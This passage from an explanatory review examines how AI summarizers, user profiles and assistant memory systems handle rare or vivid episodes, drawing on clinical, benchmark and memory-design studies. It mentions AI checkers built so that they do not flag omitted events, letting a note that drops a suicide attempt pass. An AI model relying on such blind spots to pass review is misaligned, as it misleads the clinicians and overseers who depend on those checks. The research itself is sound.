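Neither comparison scored rare, serious events separately. A summary that covered the admission, treatment and discharge could get a high rating for completeness even if it left out one alarming night.

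In *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, Yang and Ha (2026) did look for serious material, using automatic keyword checks on 139 summaries that a 12.8-billion-parameter model wrote of Korean counseling sessions. The checks flagged possible problems in both directions.

| What the check looked for | Summaries flagged |
|---|---|
| Missing keywords about trauma or violence | 21 (15.1%) |
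| Missing keywords about addiction risk | 19 (13.7%) |
| Missing keywords about self-harm or suicide | 8 (5.8%) |
| Wording that sounds too much like a definite diagnosis | 44 (31.7%) |

These flags are not confirmed errors, because a summary could describe a violent event without using any of the keywords. But the percentages could also understate the losses, because they are shares of all 139 summaries, including those of sessions in which nobody mentioned trauma. If only 42 sessions had mentioned it, for instance, 21 flags would mean that half of those sessions' summaries might have omitted the trauma.

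The same checks found no bias toward positive themes. The section on what had improved was missing from 12 summaries that should have had one, while the section on risks was missing from only 4. The numbers are small, but a model biased toward positive themes should have left out the risks section more often.

### When ordinary experiences become symptoms

Summaries of psychiatric interviews can also make people seem more unwell than they are. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of interviews that clinicians use to look for early signs of psychosis. For each type of symptom, the models rated severity and frequency and wrote a short summary to justify the ratings. Experts then checked a random tenth of the summaries by the best model, Llama-3.3-70B.

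The experts judged that 93.3% of the summaries fully represented the transcript, and none left out a safety concern. Llama-3.3-70B has had safety training, so such training doesn't prevent a model from reporting painful material when the task calls for it.

About 2.7% of the summaries contained invented statements that affected the ratings. Most of these exaggerated a real symptom by saying it was distressing or interfered with daily life, which the scoring instructions mentioned but the person had not reported. A few other summaries omitted a clarification that an experience was within the normal range, which could make the person seem more ill without any false statement.

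Zhu and colleagues also examined the 15 cases in which the model's ratings differed most from the researchers'. In 8 of them, the model had treated an unusual but normal experience as a sign of illness. For example, a model might interpret worry about being bullied as the suspiciousness associated with psychosis. Because these were the worst cases, they can't be used to estimate how often the model makes this mistake.

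The models generally rated mild symptoms as more severe and frequent than the researchers did. Part of this may come from the scale, which starts at zero, so any error about a person with no symptoms makes that person look worse. But the scale would not explain why the largest errors so often involved normal experiences.

The contrast with the life stories suggests that the direction of the error depends partly on the request. Models asked to look for symptoms made ordinary worries seem like illness, while models asked to look for meaning and values left out a death and childhood abuse. But the two studies used different models and texts, so confirming this would require giving one model the same record with both requests.

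### Invented episodes and lost context

A summary can also contain a serious episode that never happened. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes how the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organization that studies the social effects of AI, researched transcription tools in social work. Social workers told the researchers that they had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts in AI-generated documents. One said the client had never talked about suicide, according to Social Work Today. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common the error is.

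Small changes can matter too. In one of the chart summaries that the ten physicians reviewed, a patient's narrowed heart valve was "severe", but in the record it was "moderate". The summary had the right condition, but the wrong severity could have led a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

Models are especially likely to lose facts about what did not happen. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, a patient said that he had switched antidepressants because of side effects and had never had psychotherapy or stayed in a psychiatric hospital. A human report included all of this. The AI report emphasized the medication change and the side effects but left out or fragmented the rest. A reader who doesn't know that the patient has never stayed in a psychiatric hospital may overestimate how serious his history is.

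The timing of an episode is part of its context, because a week of despair ten years ago means something different from one last month. Small and colleagues reported that many of the models' false statements were about the order of events. They blamed the tool's design, which summarized each note, combined those summaries into daily ones, and then summarized the changes from day to day. Newer models can read much more text at once, so they may not need these steps.

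*CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that builds timelines from mental health records. In three cases that clinicians had checked, its timelines separated long-standing risk factors from sudden changes during a hospital stay. This resembles the distinction between traits and states, and it would have helped the man whose life summary became mostly about his addiction.

### Automatic checks can miss lost events

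Reading every record in full takes time, so developers often have another model check the summaries. That check may be designed to ignore missing events. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) printed the instructions for a model that checked clinical notes in real use. The model was told not to flag information that was in the conversation but missing from the note, so a note that left out a suicide attempt could pass.

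A checker can also report too many errors. In *CliniCIRCA*, a model flagged 262 errors in 52 summaries, almost seven times the 39 that human reviewers agreed with. The model was much better at ranking the summaries by how many errors they had, with a correlation of 0.77 between its ranking and the reviewers', so it could help reviewers decide which summaries to read first.

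## Do language models take account of how often something happened?

Checking whether a profile uses the word "often" correctly takes much more work than checking whether a summary left out a suicide attempt, which takes one search of the record. To say truthfully that the invented user often asks about cooking, a model has to decide what each of the 200 conversations is about, count those about cooking, and compare that count with the counts for other topics. No sentence in the record gives the result. But a model can find and describe the conversation about the meaning of life without reading the other 199.

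A model that is good at finding events but bad at counting them could therefore overrepresent a striking episode without any bias toward it, because it would have the episode but not the base rate.

### Counting in long texts

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of counting with questions about long documents. In Oolong-synth, one half of the benchmark, each document combines many short texts, such as news headlines, app reviews or text messages, each with a date and a user number. The texts have no labels, so a model has to classify them, for example by whether a review is positive.

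Some questions concern the whole document, such as which label is most common. Others restrict the count to certain users or concern change over time, such as whether negative reviews became more common after a certain date. Models consistently did worst on the questions about time. Someone writing a profile of a user faces similar questions, such as whether the user began to ask about the meaning of life only after a funeral.

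The table shows scores out of 100 for documents of different lengths, measured in *tokens*, the pieces of text that models process. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
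| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

GPT-5 had the best average in the first version of the paper, and a later revision added Gemini 3 Pro.

Labeling mistakes explain little of the decline. When the researchers supplied the correct label for every text, four models' scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger for longer documents. Some of the decline comes from models not answering. With documents of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output limit on reasoning before answering in 64% of cases, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions. Failures to answer matter less for profiles, because a model can easily write a profile without counting anything.

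The other half of the benchmark, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many spells a character cast. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.7 on single episodes and 54.1 on sets of three. Players may discuss one dice roll for several turns, or cancel it and roll again, so a model has to recognize when several mentions refer to one event. A model would face the same problem with the invented user's three conversations about a quarrel, which could be about one quarrel or three.

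Newer models still count much less reliably than they find facts. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on Oolong-synth and on RULER, an older benchmark that mostly requires finding facts hidden in a long text. On RULER, GPT-5.4 scored between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1 at every length from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. On Oolong-synth, its score fell from 0.72 to 0.48 over the same range. Random guessing would have scored 0.23 at 10,000 tokens and 0.16 at 320,000. Sandlund used only 30 Oolong-synth questions per length, so small differences between neighboring lengths mean little, but the overall fall is large.

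*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 Oolong-synth questions with documents of about 128,000 tokens. The model got 64% right when it read the document directly, and between 70% and 86% when it had software that let it search the document, run programs or split up the work. The best of these setups also cost less than a third as much as direct reading.

However, tools don't always help. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool and a way to run code, with a limit of five steps, instead of the full Dungeons & Dragons transcripts. Its scores fell by 16 to 18 points. Keyword search is good for finding a particular spell, but a count will be too low if the search misses some of the times a character cast it.

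### Why large counts go wrong

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid records in long passages and asked models how many there were. They tested 12 small and medium-sized models with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In passages of only 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without thinking was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Thinking raised each model's average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, though counting many records in long passages remained difficult.

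The model uses different internal processes to count with and without thinking. Without thinking, certain attention heads spread their attention over all the records at once, just before the model answers, and neighboring totals become harder to tell apart as the number of records grows. When the researchers disabled 32 of these heads in Qwen3-8B, its count changed by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% when they disabled random heads in the same layers. With thinking, the model goes through the records one by one, attending to the next record each time.

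Going one by one still leaves room for error. If a model has a probability *γ* of getting each step wrong, and the errors are independent, its chance of an exactly correct count of *N* records is

(1 − *γ*)^*N*.

With *γ* = 1%, a model would correctly count the invented user's 3 conversations about the quarrel 97% of the time, but would correctly count the 110 about spreadsheets and email only 33% of the time.

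The effect on the profile would be too small for readers to notice. If every error were a missed conversation, the model would miss about one of the 110 on average, and the estimated share of the record would fall from 55% to 54.5%.

Oolong's scoring also doesn't reflect how much an error would matter in a profile. A numerical answer that is off by *e* earns 0.75^*e* points. An answer of 100 when the truth is 110 earns 0.06, although the error would barely change a description of the user, whereas an answer of 3 when the truth is 1 earns 0.56, even if it triples the apparent frequency of conversations about the meaning of life.

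The number of items matters too. If the invented user's 200 conversations average 500 words, the record is about 130,000 tokens long, near the length where models did poorly. But most Oolong-synth documents of that length contain more than a thousand short texts. The record has about as many items as an Oolong document of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, for which GPT-5 scored about 85.

Current models can therefore probably tell that the invented user asks about spreadsheets far more often than about the meaning of life, at least when asked. Every Oolong-synth question requires a count or a comparison, while a request for a profile usually mentions neither. A model that scores well on Oolong can work out proportions, but it may not do so when it describes a person.

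### Tests of human biases on models

*Base-rate neglect* is psychologists' term for ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included it in a large set of tests for human-like biases given to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Details that should have made no difference shifted the models' judgments by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. But this score combines base-rate neglect with three other biases, such as continuing with something because one has already invested in it, so a model could get the same score whether or not it neglected base rates.

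Another group of tests in *CogBias* has "salience" in its name, but the reported score measures how often a model's choice between two items depended on which came first, not whether vivid content affected the choice.

The researchers came closer to the availability heuristic when they examined the internal activity of Llama and Qwen. They told the models that vivid or recent events are easier to recall and often feel more frequent than they are. One version of the prompt added that ease of recall is a poor guide to true frequency. Simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to identify which version of a prompt it had received, with an average accuracy of 97.8% across all four groups of biases. The researchers gave the two versions the same structure to make it harder for a classifier to succeed by merely detecting an instruction, but the wording still differed. The result shows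 that the models' internal activity reflected the difference between the prompts, but it doesn't establish that vivid events inflated their estimates of frequency.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of salience. Its title refers to a question in which a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters from home and asks whether to walk or drive. Some models recommended walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. The test has 1,145 questions with this kind of trap, in which numbers and other details suggest a calculation although the plan is impossible. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of questions, and eight models avoided it in fewer than 30%. The models did worse as the number of distracting figures in a question increased.

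In many cases, the models had the knowledge they needed. Some pointed out the problem and then answered as if it didn't exist. When the researchers followed up without the distracting task, the models could often state the relevant fact.

These percentages don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong model had already gotten wrong. Salience also has a narrower meaning here than in psychology. The details that distracted the models were explicit and easy to calculate with, but not emotional or rare.

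The result may still be relevant to profiles. The models overlooked something that nobody had stated, and base rates are also unstated. The invented user asks about the meaning of life in one conversation, but nothing in the record states that the other 199 were about something else. Models that answer from what is explicit would tend to mention the question and omit "once in 200 conversations". Testing this would require records in which the user sometimes states the frequency, for example by writing, "We hardly ever fight."

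A record like that would also set an anecdote against a statistic, which neither *CogBias* nor the car wash study reports doing. Suppose the user says that she and her sister get along on all but one or two days a year, then describes one of those days in detail. If the profile called the relationship stormy, the model would have given the story more weight than the number, much as people who read about one woman on welfare changed their views of recipients in general.

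Counting errors and distraction by explicit details both appear in models from 2026. *CogBias* studied human-like biases in models released in 2024, so it is a weak guide to whether current models neglect base rates.

### When rare material disappears

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that unusual opinions do poorly in models' summaries of what many people think, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply favored the unusual. Models summarized 1,000 opinions from Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed people's lives. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

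The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. The opinions of those who said yes scored lower than the rest, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Second, software picked out the opinions that differed most in content from similar opinions. These scored lower by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the difference was at most 0.002.

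The gaps are small, and the scoring model may account for part of them. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. It might also give an oddly worded opinion a low score even when the summary covers the point, and the comparison with random opinions would not reveal this.

A lower score also doesn't mean that an opinion got less than its share of the summary. Suppose 950 people support a policy, 50 oppose it, and a 100-word summary gives 90 words to support and 10 to opposition. Opponents would find less of their view in the summary than supporters would, but the representation ratio for opposition would be 0.10/0.05 = 2, or twice its share. The study is therefore good evidence that models don't give the most coverage to the rarest opinions, but it doesn't show whether they give rare opinions more space than their frequency justifies.

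Being rare is also different from being striking, as two opinions in the study show. One participant wrote about using AI to talk about post-traumatic stress while feeling alone and unsupported. This is emotional, but many others also mentioned AI as a source of support. Another participant used AI to help brew kombucha, which is unusual but not very striking. The software picked out the opinion about kombucha and not the one about post-traumatic stress.

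The study grouped opinions by how unusual they were, so its averages don't show what happens to an opinion that is both rare and gripping. A summary might keep such an opinion even if it would leave out the kombucha, just as the summaries of clinical trials usually kept adverse effects.

### First, last or vivid?

An episode can also dominate a profile because of where it appears in the record. Deas and McKeown found that every model they tested drew most on the first passage it received. Huang and colleagues found that the share of choices that depended on which of two items came first ranged from 30% for GPT-4o-mini to 66% for Qwen. On multiple-choice questions about opinions, all three models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with the 36.8% expected by chance.

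The opinion study, by contrast, reports that the order of the opinions did not meaningfully affect the summaries, although its introduction lists order bias among the problems it identified. Repetition may explain this result. When hundreds of people answer the same question, the main views appear at the beginning, middle and end, so moving any one opinion changes little.

The position of a rare episode in a person's record can greatly change its weight. Suppose a model gives the first and last conversations ten times as much weight as each of the others. The conversation about the meaning of life would then have 4.6% of the total weight if it came first or last, but only 0.5% anywhere else. The 110 conversations about spreadsheets and email would together have between 50% and 59% in any order. An effect of position could therefore look like an effect of vividness whenever the vivid episode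 is also the most recent. This may be common, since a crisis could be the reason someone asks for a summary.

Researchers can separate the two by shuffling the record several times and asking the model for a new profile each time. Each conversation should keep its date, so that the shuffled record still shows when it took place.

### What each error would do to the invented profile

These explanations predict different mistakes in a profile of the invented user, though some would look the same in a single profile.

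| Possible cause | Likely mistake | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model counts badly | All five topics get similar space, or "often" describes something that happened once | Ask how many conversations concern each topic |
| The model can count but doesn't | The same mistakes, but correct numbers on request | Compare the numbers with the profile |
| Rare material gets lost | The profile omits the meaning of life and would also omit a single mention of an allergy | Add more conversations on each topic and see when it appears |
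| Position matters | The profile emphasizes whatever came first or last | Shuffle the record |
| Vividness matters | The meaning of life gets more space than an equally rare question about import duties | Swap one for the other in the same position |

Only the last row describes the bias that psychologists looked for in their experiments on vivid messages. The evidence from models is strongest for the first row, but Oolong's scores don't show the direction of the errors. Random errors would make many users' profiles inaccurate without making people in general seem more troubled or more dramatic than they are. A consistent skew would require a pattern in the errors, such as undercounting frequent topics more than rare ones.

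The errors can also cancel out. A model that usually drops rare material might keep the conversation about the meaning of life because it was the most recent, and give it one short clause at the end. The profile would look well proportioned even though the model had not counted how often each topic came up.

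## How do memory systems decide which episodes to keep and recall?

A model that reads all 200 of the invented user's conversations could at least count them, but assistants rarely reread someone's whole history before each reply. Instead, they rely on a *memory system*, the part of an assistant that stores information about a user and brings it into later conversations.

Most memory systems extract notes from conversations, score them, merge them with older notes, and retrieve a few when the user asks for something. Any of these steps can favor vivid episodes, and some systems are designed to do so.

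### Extracting notes

To extract notes, a system usually gives a model a conversation and asks what is worth remembering. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a study of how models write memories, includes one such prompt, which limits the model to 16 items of durable information that would be useful in future conversations and excludes greetings, passing details and duplicates.

Nothing in this prompt favors emotion, but a request to fix a spreadsheet formula contains little that will still matter next month, while a question about whether life has meaning seems to reveal something lasting. So the invented user's 110 conversations about spreadsheets and email might produce only a handful of notes, while the single conversation about meaning produces one or two.

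What is worth remembering also depends on the person. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one user who is working on a long-term cooking project and another who only occasionally wants a recipe. In simulations of 20 users over 15 to 20 months, memory systems kept much more of what the users would need later when the systems skipped every conversation that the researchers knew to be a passing inquiry. Automatic methods for recognizing such conversations brought only small gains. One clue is whether the user keeps returning to a project, but a system that examines each conversation separately can't use it.

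When choosing what to save, a memory system can favor unusual events without losing track of ordinary ones. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot the team built to imitate a particular person using data that includes fitness tracker readings. It stores significant deviations in readings such as heart rate, along with hourly and daily summaries. An assistant could do the same with conversations by keeping separate notes on the unusual ones and a monthly tally of the rest.

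### Scoring notes

An *importance score* is a number that a memory system gives an episode to decide whether to keep or recall it. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) describes an influential early version, used in a simulated village where ChatGPT controlled the characters. Each character had a log of what it had done and seen, and ChatGPT rated the "likely poignancy" of each new entry from 1 to 10. The prompt gave brushing teeth as an example of a purely mundane event and a breakup as an extremely poignant one. ChatGPT gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8.

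Poignant events are usually vivid, so this score favors vividness by design. ChatGPT also rated each event on its own, so the score didn't depend on how often something had happened. This suited Park and colleagues, who wanted believable fictional characters, but it works less well for a profile of a real person. For example, a model might rate "I'm allergic to peanuts" little higher than a remark about breakfast, because the sentence isn't poignant.

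Coll and colleagues had GPT-4o rate memories from 0 to 10 for their importance to a particular person, given that person's circumstances and preferences. To check the ratings, they gave 73 people aged 18 to 70 the same background information and asked them to empathize with the person and rate 22 example memories. GPT-4o's ratings consistently fell within one standard deviation of the human average.

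This test is lenient. If people's ratings of a memory averaged 6 with a standard deviation of 2, any score from 4 to 8 would pass. GPT-4o could therefore rate every emotional memory a point higher than people did and still seem to agree with them.

Even perfect agreement between a model's scores and people's ratings wouldn't show that the scores are right for a profile. People who empathize with someone will probably rate a breakup far above a trip to the supermarket, and they may be correct about which mattered more to that person. But the rating can mislead a system that uses it to choose evidence for a general description. In Morewedge and Todorov's experiments, one unusual choice of pen influenced people's predictions more than an ordinary choice did. If that was a mistake, a model that rates memories just as people do could repeat it in every profile it writes.

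An importance score may not favor emotional events, even if its name suggests that it does. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) calls one of its five factors "amygdala tagging", after a part of the brain that helps strengthen emotional memories, but the factor measures the importance of the people or things an event mentions. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory designs, warns that such terms are not evidence that a model's memory works like a person's.

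Other designs favor surprising input. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans + MIRAS*, describe an experimental Google model that gives priority to input that differs from its predictions, such as a picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report. They compare this to people's memory for surprising or highly emotional events, but the model measures only surprise. The memory in *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026) likewise stores new input more strongly than repeated input. If a person's record is mostly about grief, designs like these might favor a dull question about import duties because it is unexpected.

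A score can also work against both vivid and important episodes. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) gives a weight of 0.4 to an episode's similarity to what comes later, 0.3 to its recency and 0.3 to how many names and numbers it contains for its length. The system discards most episodes that score below 0.3. Suppose the conversation about meaning was the 100th of 200 and scored 0.1 for both similarity and names and numbers. Its total would be

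0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.22,

so the system would discard it. It would also discard the only mention of an allergy if that conversation had the same values.

### Merging notes

Memory Bank, a Google service for developers who build assistants, compares new information with its existing memories so that near-copies don't accumulate. According to Google Cloud's *Generate memories*, it creates a new memory if nothing overlaps, updates an existing one if the subject is similar, and deletes one that the new information contradicts.

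However, a model would need the number of duplicates to work out a base rate. The 110 conversations about spreadsheets and email could end up as one note, just like the single conversation about meaning. Memory Bank saves earlier versions of each memory, so a developer could estimate how often a subject came up, but a model that reads only the current text could not. Storing a count with each note would solve this.

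Some systems also combine notes into broader conclusions, which Park and colleagues called *reflection*. Their system added up the importance scores of recent events and started a reflection when the total passed 150, roughly two or three times a day. ChatGPT read the 100 latest entries in a character's log and proposed the three most salient questions that could be answered from them. It then retrieved entries relevant to each question and drew conclusions, for example that a character was dedicated to his research. These conclusions went into the log, where later reflections could build on them.

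The trigger depends on importance, so emotional periods produce more conclusions. It takes 19 events rated 8 to bring the total past 150, but 76 events rated 2. In a long run of events rated 8, each event would also stay among the latest 100 entries for about four or five reflections, compared with one or two in a quiet period. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difference by starting a reflection after every 10 observations, whatever their scores.

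Park and colleagues introduced reflection partly because frequency alone could give poor answers. In their example, they asked a character called Klaus which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. Without reflection, he chose Wolfgang, a neighbor he met often but only in passing. With reflection, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. Maria is the better answer because the question was about whose company Klaus would enjoy. But the evidence for his interest in research was a series of ordinary entries about reading and writing, so reflection can also draw on routine behavior.

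### How rewriting damages memories

Each merge may also change what the system has already stored. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that revise written lessons from past tasks as they go. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 started with 19 puzzles it could solve without any memory. It then updated its lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it could solve only about 53% of the same puzzles when it used the lessons. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

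The researchers also let four models inspect, revise and delete their own memories as they worked through a longer series of puzzles. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each model solved.

| Model | Without memory | At its best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

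Memory helped every model at first, but only Claude Sonnet 5 was still better off with it at the end.

Zhang and colleagues traced the damage partly to models combining experiences that didn't belong together. Models also dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied and drew overly narrow lessons from repetitive examples.

The experiments used puzzles and other tasks with clear measures of success, so the percentages don't carry over to profiles of people. But losing the conditions attached to a memory would matter a great deal in a profile. Suppose a note begins as "In the week after a funeral, the user asked once whether life has meaning." A later version might read "The user has asked whether life has meaning," and the next "The user often thinks about the meaning of life." If each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of dropping "once", the word would have a 21% chance of surviving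 30 rewrites.

A system that has kept the original conversation can correct such a mistake. In the puzzle experiments, models that could keep their original episodes were about twice as accurate as models that had to turn every episode into a lesson. They did just as well when the researchers stopped them from writing lessons.

### Retrieving notes

Even a well-kept memory usually holds more than a model needs for one reply, so the system has to rank its notes. Park and colleagues used the formula

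score = *α*₁ × recency + *α*₂ × importance + *α*₃ × relevance,

with each component rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and all three weights set to 1. Relevance is how similar a memory's meaning is to the current situation. Before rescaling, recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of simulated time since the system last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six days.

Suppose the invented user asks for help planning a busy week. The table uses invented values to compare two memories with importance ratings of 2 and 9.

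| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet for tracking deadlines | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| Whether life has meaning | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.79 |

The conversation about meaning ranks higher, although it is older and less relevant. Retrieving it also resets its recency, which gives it an advantage the next time. The formula does not include how often the user raised either subject.

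*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) counts Generative Agents among three foundational memory systems, and newer designs still use versions of its formula. Coll and colleagues kept its equal weights. Li and colleagues gave importance a weight of 0.4 and the other two components 0.3 each, which would widen the gap between the two memories in the table.

*Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) reports that adding a salience score to relevance let important but off-topic memories crowd into the results. Its system multiplies them instead:

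score = relevance × (1 + 0.3 × salience).

Salience can now raise a score by at most 30%. With the relevance values in the table, the conversation about meaning could score no more than 0.39, while the one about the spreadsheet would score at least 0.70. The paper also recommends never using salience to delete memories, because deletion by importance tends to remove constraints, such as a peanut allergy, first.

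### Favoring emotion on purpose

Some designers want memory systems to favor emotional memories. In *PsychoAgent*, Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026) argue that a search by similarity can miss an event because its wording differs from the current conversation, even when the event still affects whom someone trusts. They also point out that emotion affects what people remember. They wanted to model human decisions in a conflict, so reproducing this tendency was part of their aim.

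PsychoAgent stores a factual record of each significant event and a separate emotional interpretation of it. It retrieves the 10 factual memories most similar to the situation. For emotional memories, it first finds the 30 most similar, then keeps the 10 with the highest emotional salience. The first step should exclude intense memories unrelated to the subject. But if a user wanted ideas for dinner, the system might select 30 memories about cooking and keep the 10 most emotional, including one about a meal after a funeral.

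Amanlou and colleagues tested PsychoAgent on three invented conflicts, about family finances, criticism at work and a friend's betrayal. For each, they marked 10 of 36 emotional memories as critical. PsychoAgent retrieved 9.3 of the 10 on average, compared with 5.0 for a version that ranked emotional memories only by similarity.

The test favored PsychoAgent because the critical memories concerned painful themes such as guilt and fear of abandonment. The first filter removed only 6 of the 36 memories, so emotional salience largely determined the result. With just three conflicts, the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. Five people rated the responses without knowing which system produced them. They gave PsychoAgent 4.76 out of 5 and the similarity version 4.62, which was also not a significant difference.

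*Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that also weighs emotional salience, but considers whether an emotion recurs and whether it matters for decisions. These criteria are meant to keep fleeting moods out of long-term memory. The system would give the invented user's one question about meaning less of an advantage than a ranking based only on emotion would.

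### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published

Commercial assistants probably affect many more people than these research systems, but their makers publish much less detail. When ChatGPT's memory launched in 2024, it saved individual notes during a conversation, often at the user's request. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the current approach, in which a background process builds and updates a user's memory from many chats.

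OpenAI lists three goals for this memory: to carry useful context forward, to follow preferences and constraints, and to stay current. It tests whether ChatGPT can recall facts about a user, such as which camera they own, whether it suggests vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, and whether it recognizes that a trip has ended. None of the published tests measures proportion, so a system could pass all three and still describe the invented user mainly as someone who wonders whether life has meaning. *MemEmo* (2026), an academic benchmark that tests how memory systems handle emotional information, gives equal weight to extraction, updating, reasoning and resolving conflicts, and also has no separate score for proportion.

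Frequency seems to play some part in ChatGPT's memory. A post on OpenAI's forum, *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, reports that a help article listed recency and how often someone discusses a topic among the factors that keep a memory "top of mind". TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* describes a 2025 update that moved recently discussed topics up the list of saved memories and neglected ones down. But OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, doesn't name these factors. It says only that ChatGPT decides which information is relevant, and that the summary users see may omit less relevant details.

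Anthropic has moved from summaries to separate notes. Claude used to combine a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours, and some business customers still have that version. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now saves topics during a conversation. It may therefore have to decide whether a topic is worth saving before it is clear whether the user will return to it.

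*Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the everyday context that Claude remembers, such as a user's work, projects, preferences and the people in their life. By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, religious beliefs and politics. This could keep a brief mental health crisis from dominating a profile, but it also excludes useful facts. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude can consider when suggesting recipes if the user changes the setting. A quarrel with a sister doesn't clearly fall into any of the sensitive categories Anthropic names.

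By default, Google's Memory Bank stores "significant" personal information, preferences, important milestones or conclusions in a conversation, and anything the user asks it to remember. Developers can replace these categories with their own. The model has to judge what counts as "significant" or "important", so it could favor a dramatic event over a routine one. Google has published less about Gemini, its own assistant. *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* describes what Gemini remembers only as "key details and preferences". Google's help page on connecting Gemini to other apps lists sources such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube, but doesn't explain how Gemini weighs one email or photo against thousands of others.

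## What do assistants' profiles of real users contain?

Companies publish little about how their assistants weigh one conversation against another, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to request the personal data a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data under this right and donated it to research.

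ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of the users, or about 32 per person. Each was a short note that ChatGPT could use in later conversations. Only 84 of the notes (4%) followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save". A keyword search misses requests phrased in other ways, but the notes still mostly reflect what the model selected rather than what users asked it to keep.

### Desires, intentions and emotions

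Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for references to people's mental states in the notes, and it found at least one in 52% of them. The table shows what these psychological notes were about. The percentages add up to more than the total because a note can belong to several categories.

| Mental state | Share of psychological notes | Share of all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | 73% | 38% |
| Intentions | 16% | 8% |
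| Emotions | 14% | 7% |
| Beliefs | 11% | 6% |
| Knowledge | 7% | 4% |
| Perceptions | 7% | 4% |
| Understanding of nonliteral language | 2% | 1% |

"Psychological" is a broad label. It covers desires, including preferences and goals, so a note that someone wants shorter emails would count. One note recorded that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was, and another that a user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas.

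Emotions appeared in one in 14 of the notes ChatGPT saved, and desires appeared five times as often. If ChatGPT mainly saved whatever was most emotional, the share of notes about emotions should be far higher. Dash and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT favors lasting information over passing states, which is also OpenAI's stated policy.

The 7% share of emotional notes is a rough guide to how much vivid material ChatGPT kept. A note about a car accident can be vivid without naming a feeling, and a dull note can name one, such as "the user is happy with the new layout." GPT-4o's labels also differed from those of human annotators about 7% of the time on average, which is as large as the share itself. OpenAI's documentation said ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless asked. A model could give extra weight to emotional material and still save little of it because of such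 a rule.

### Is 7% too much?

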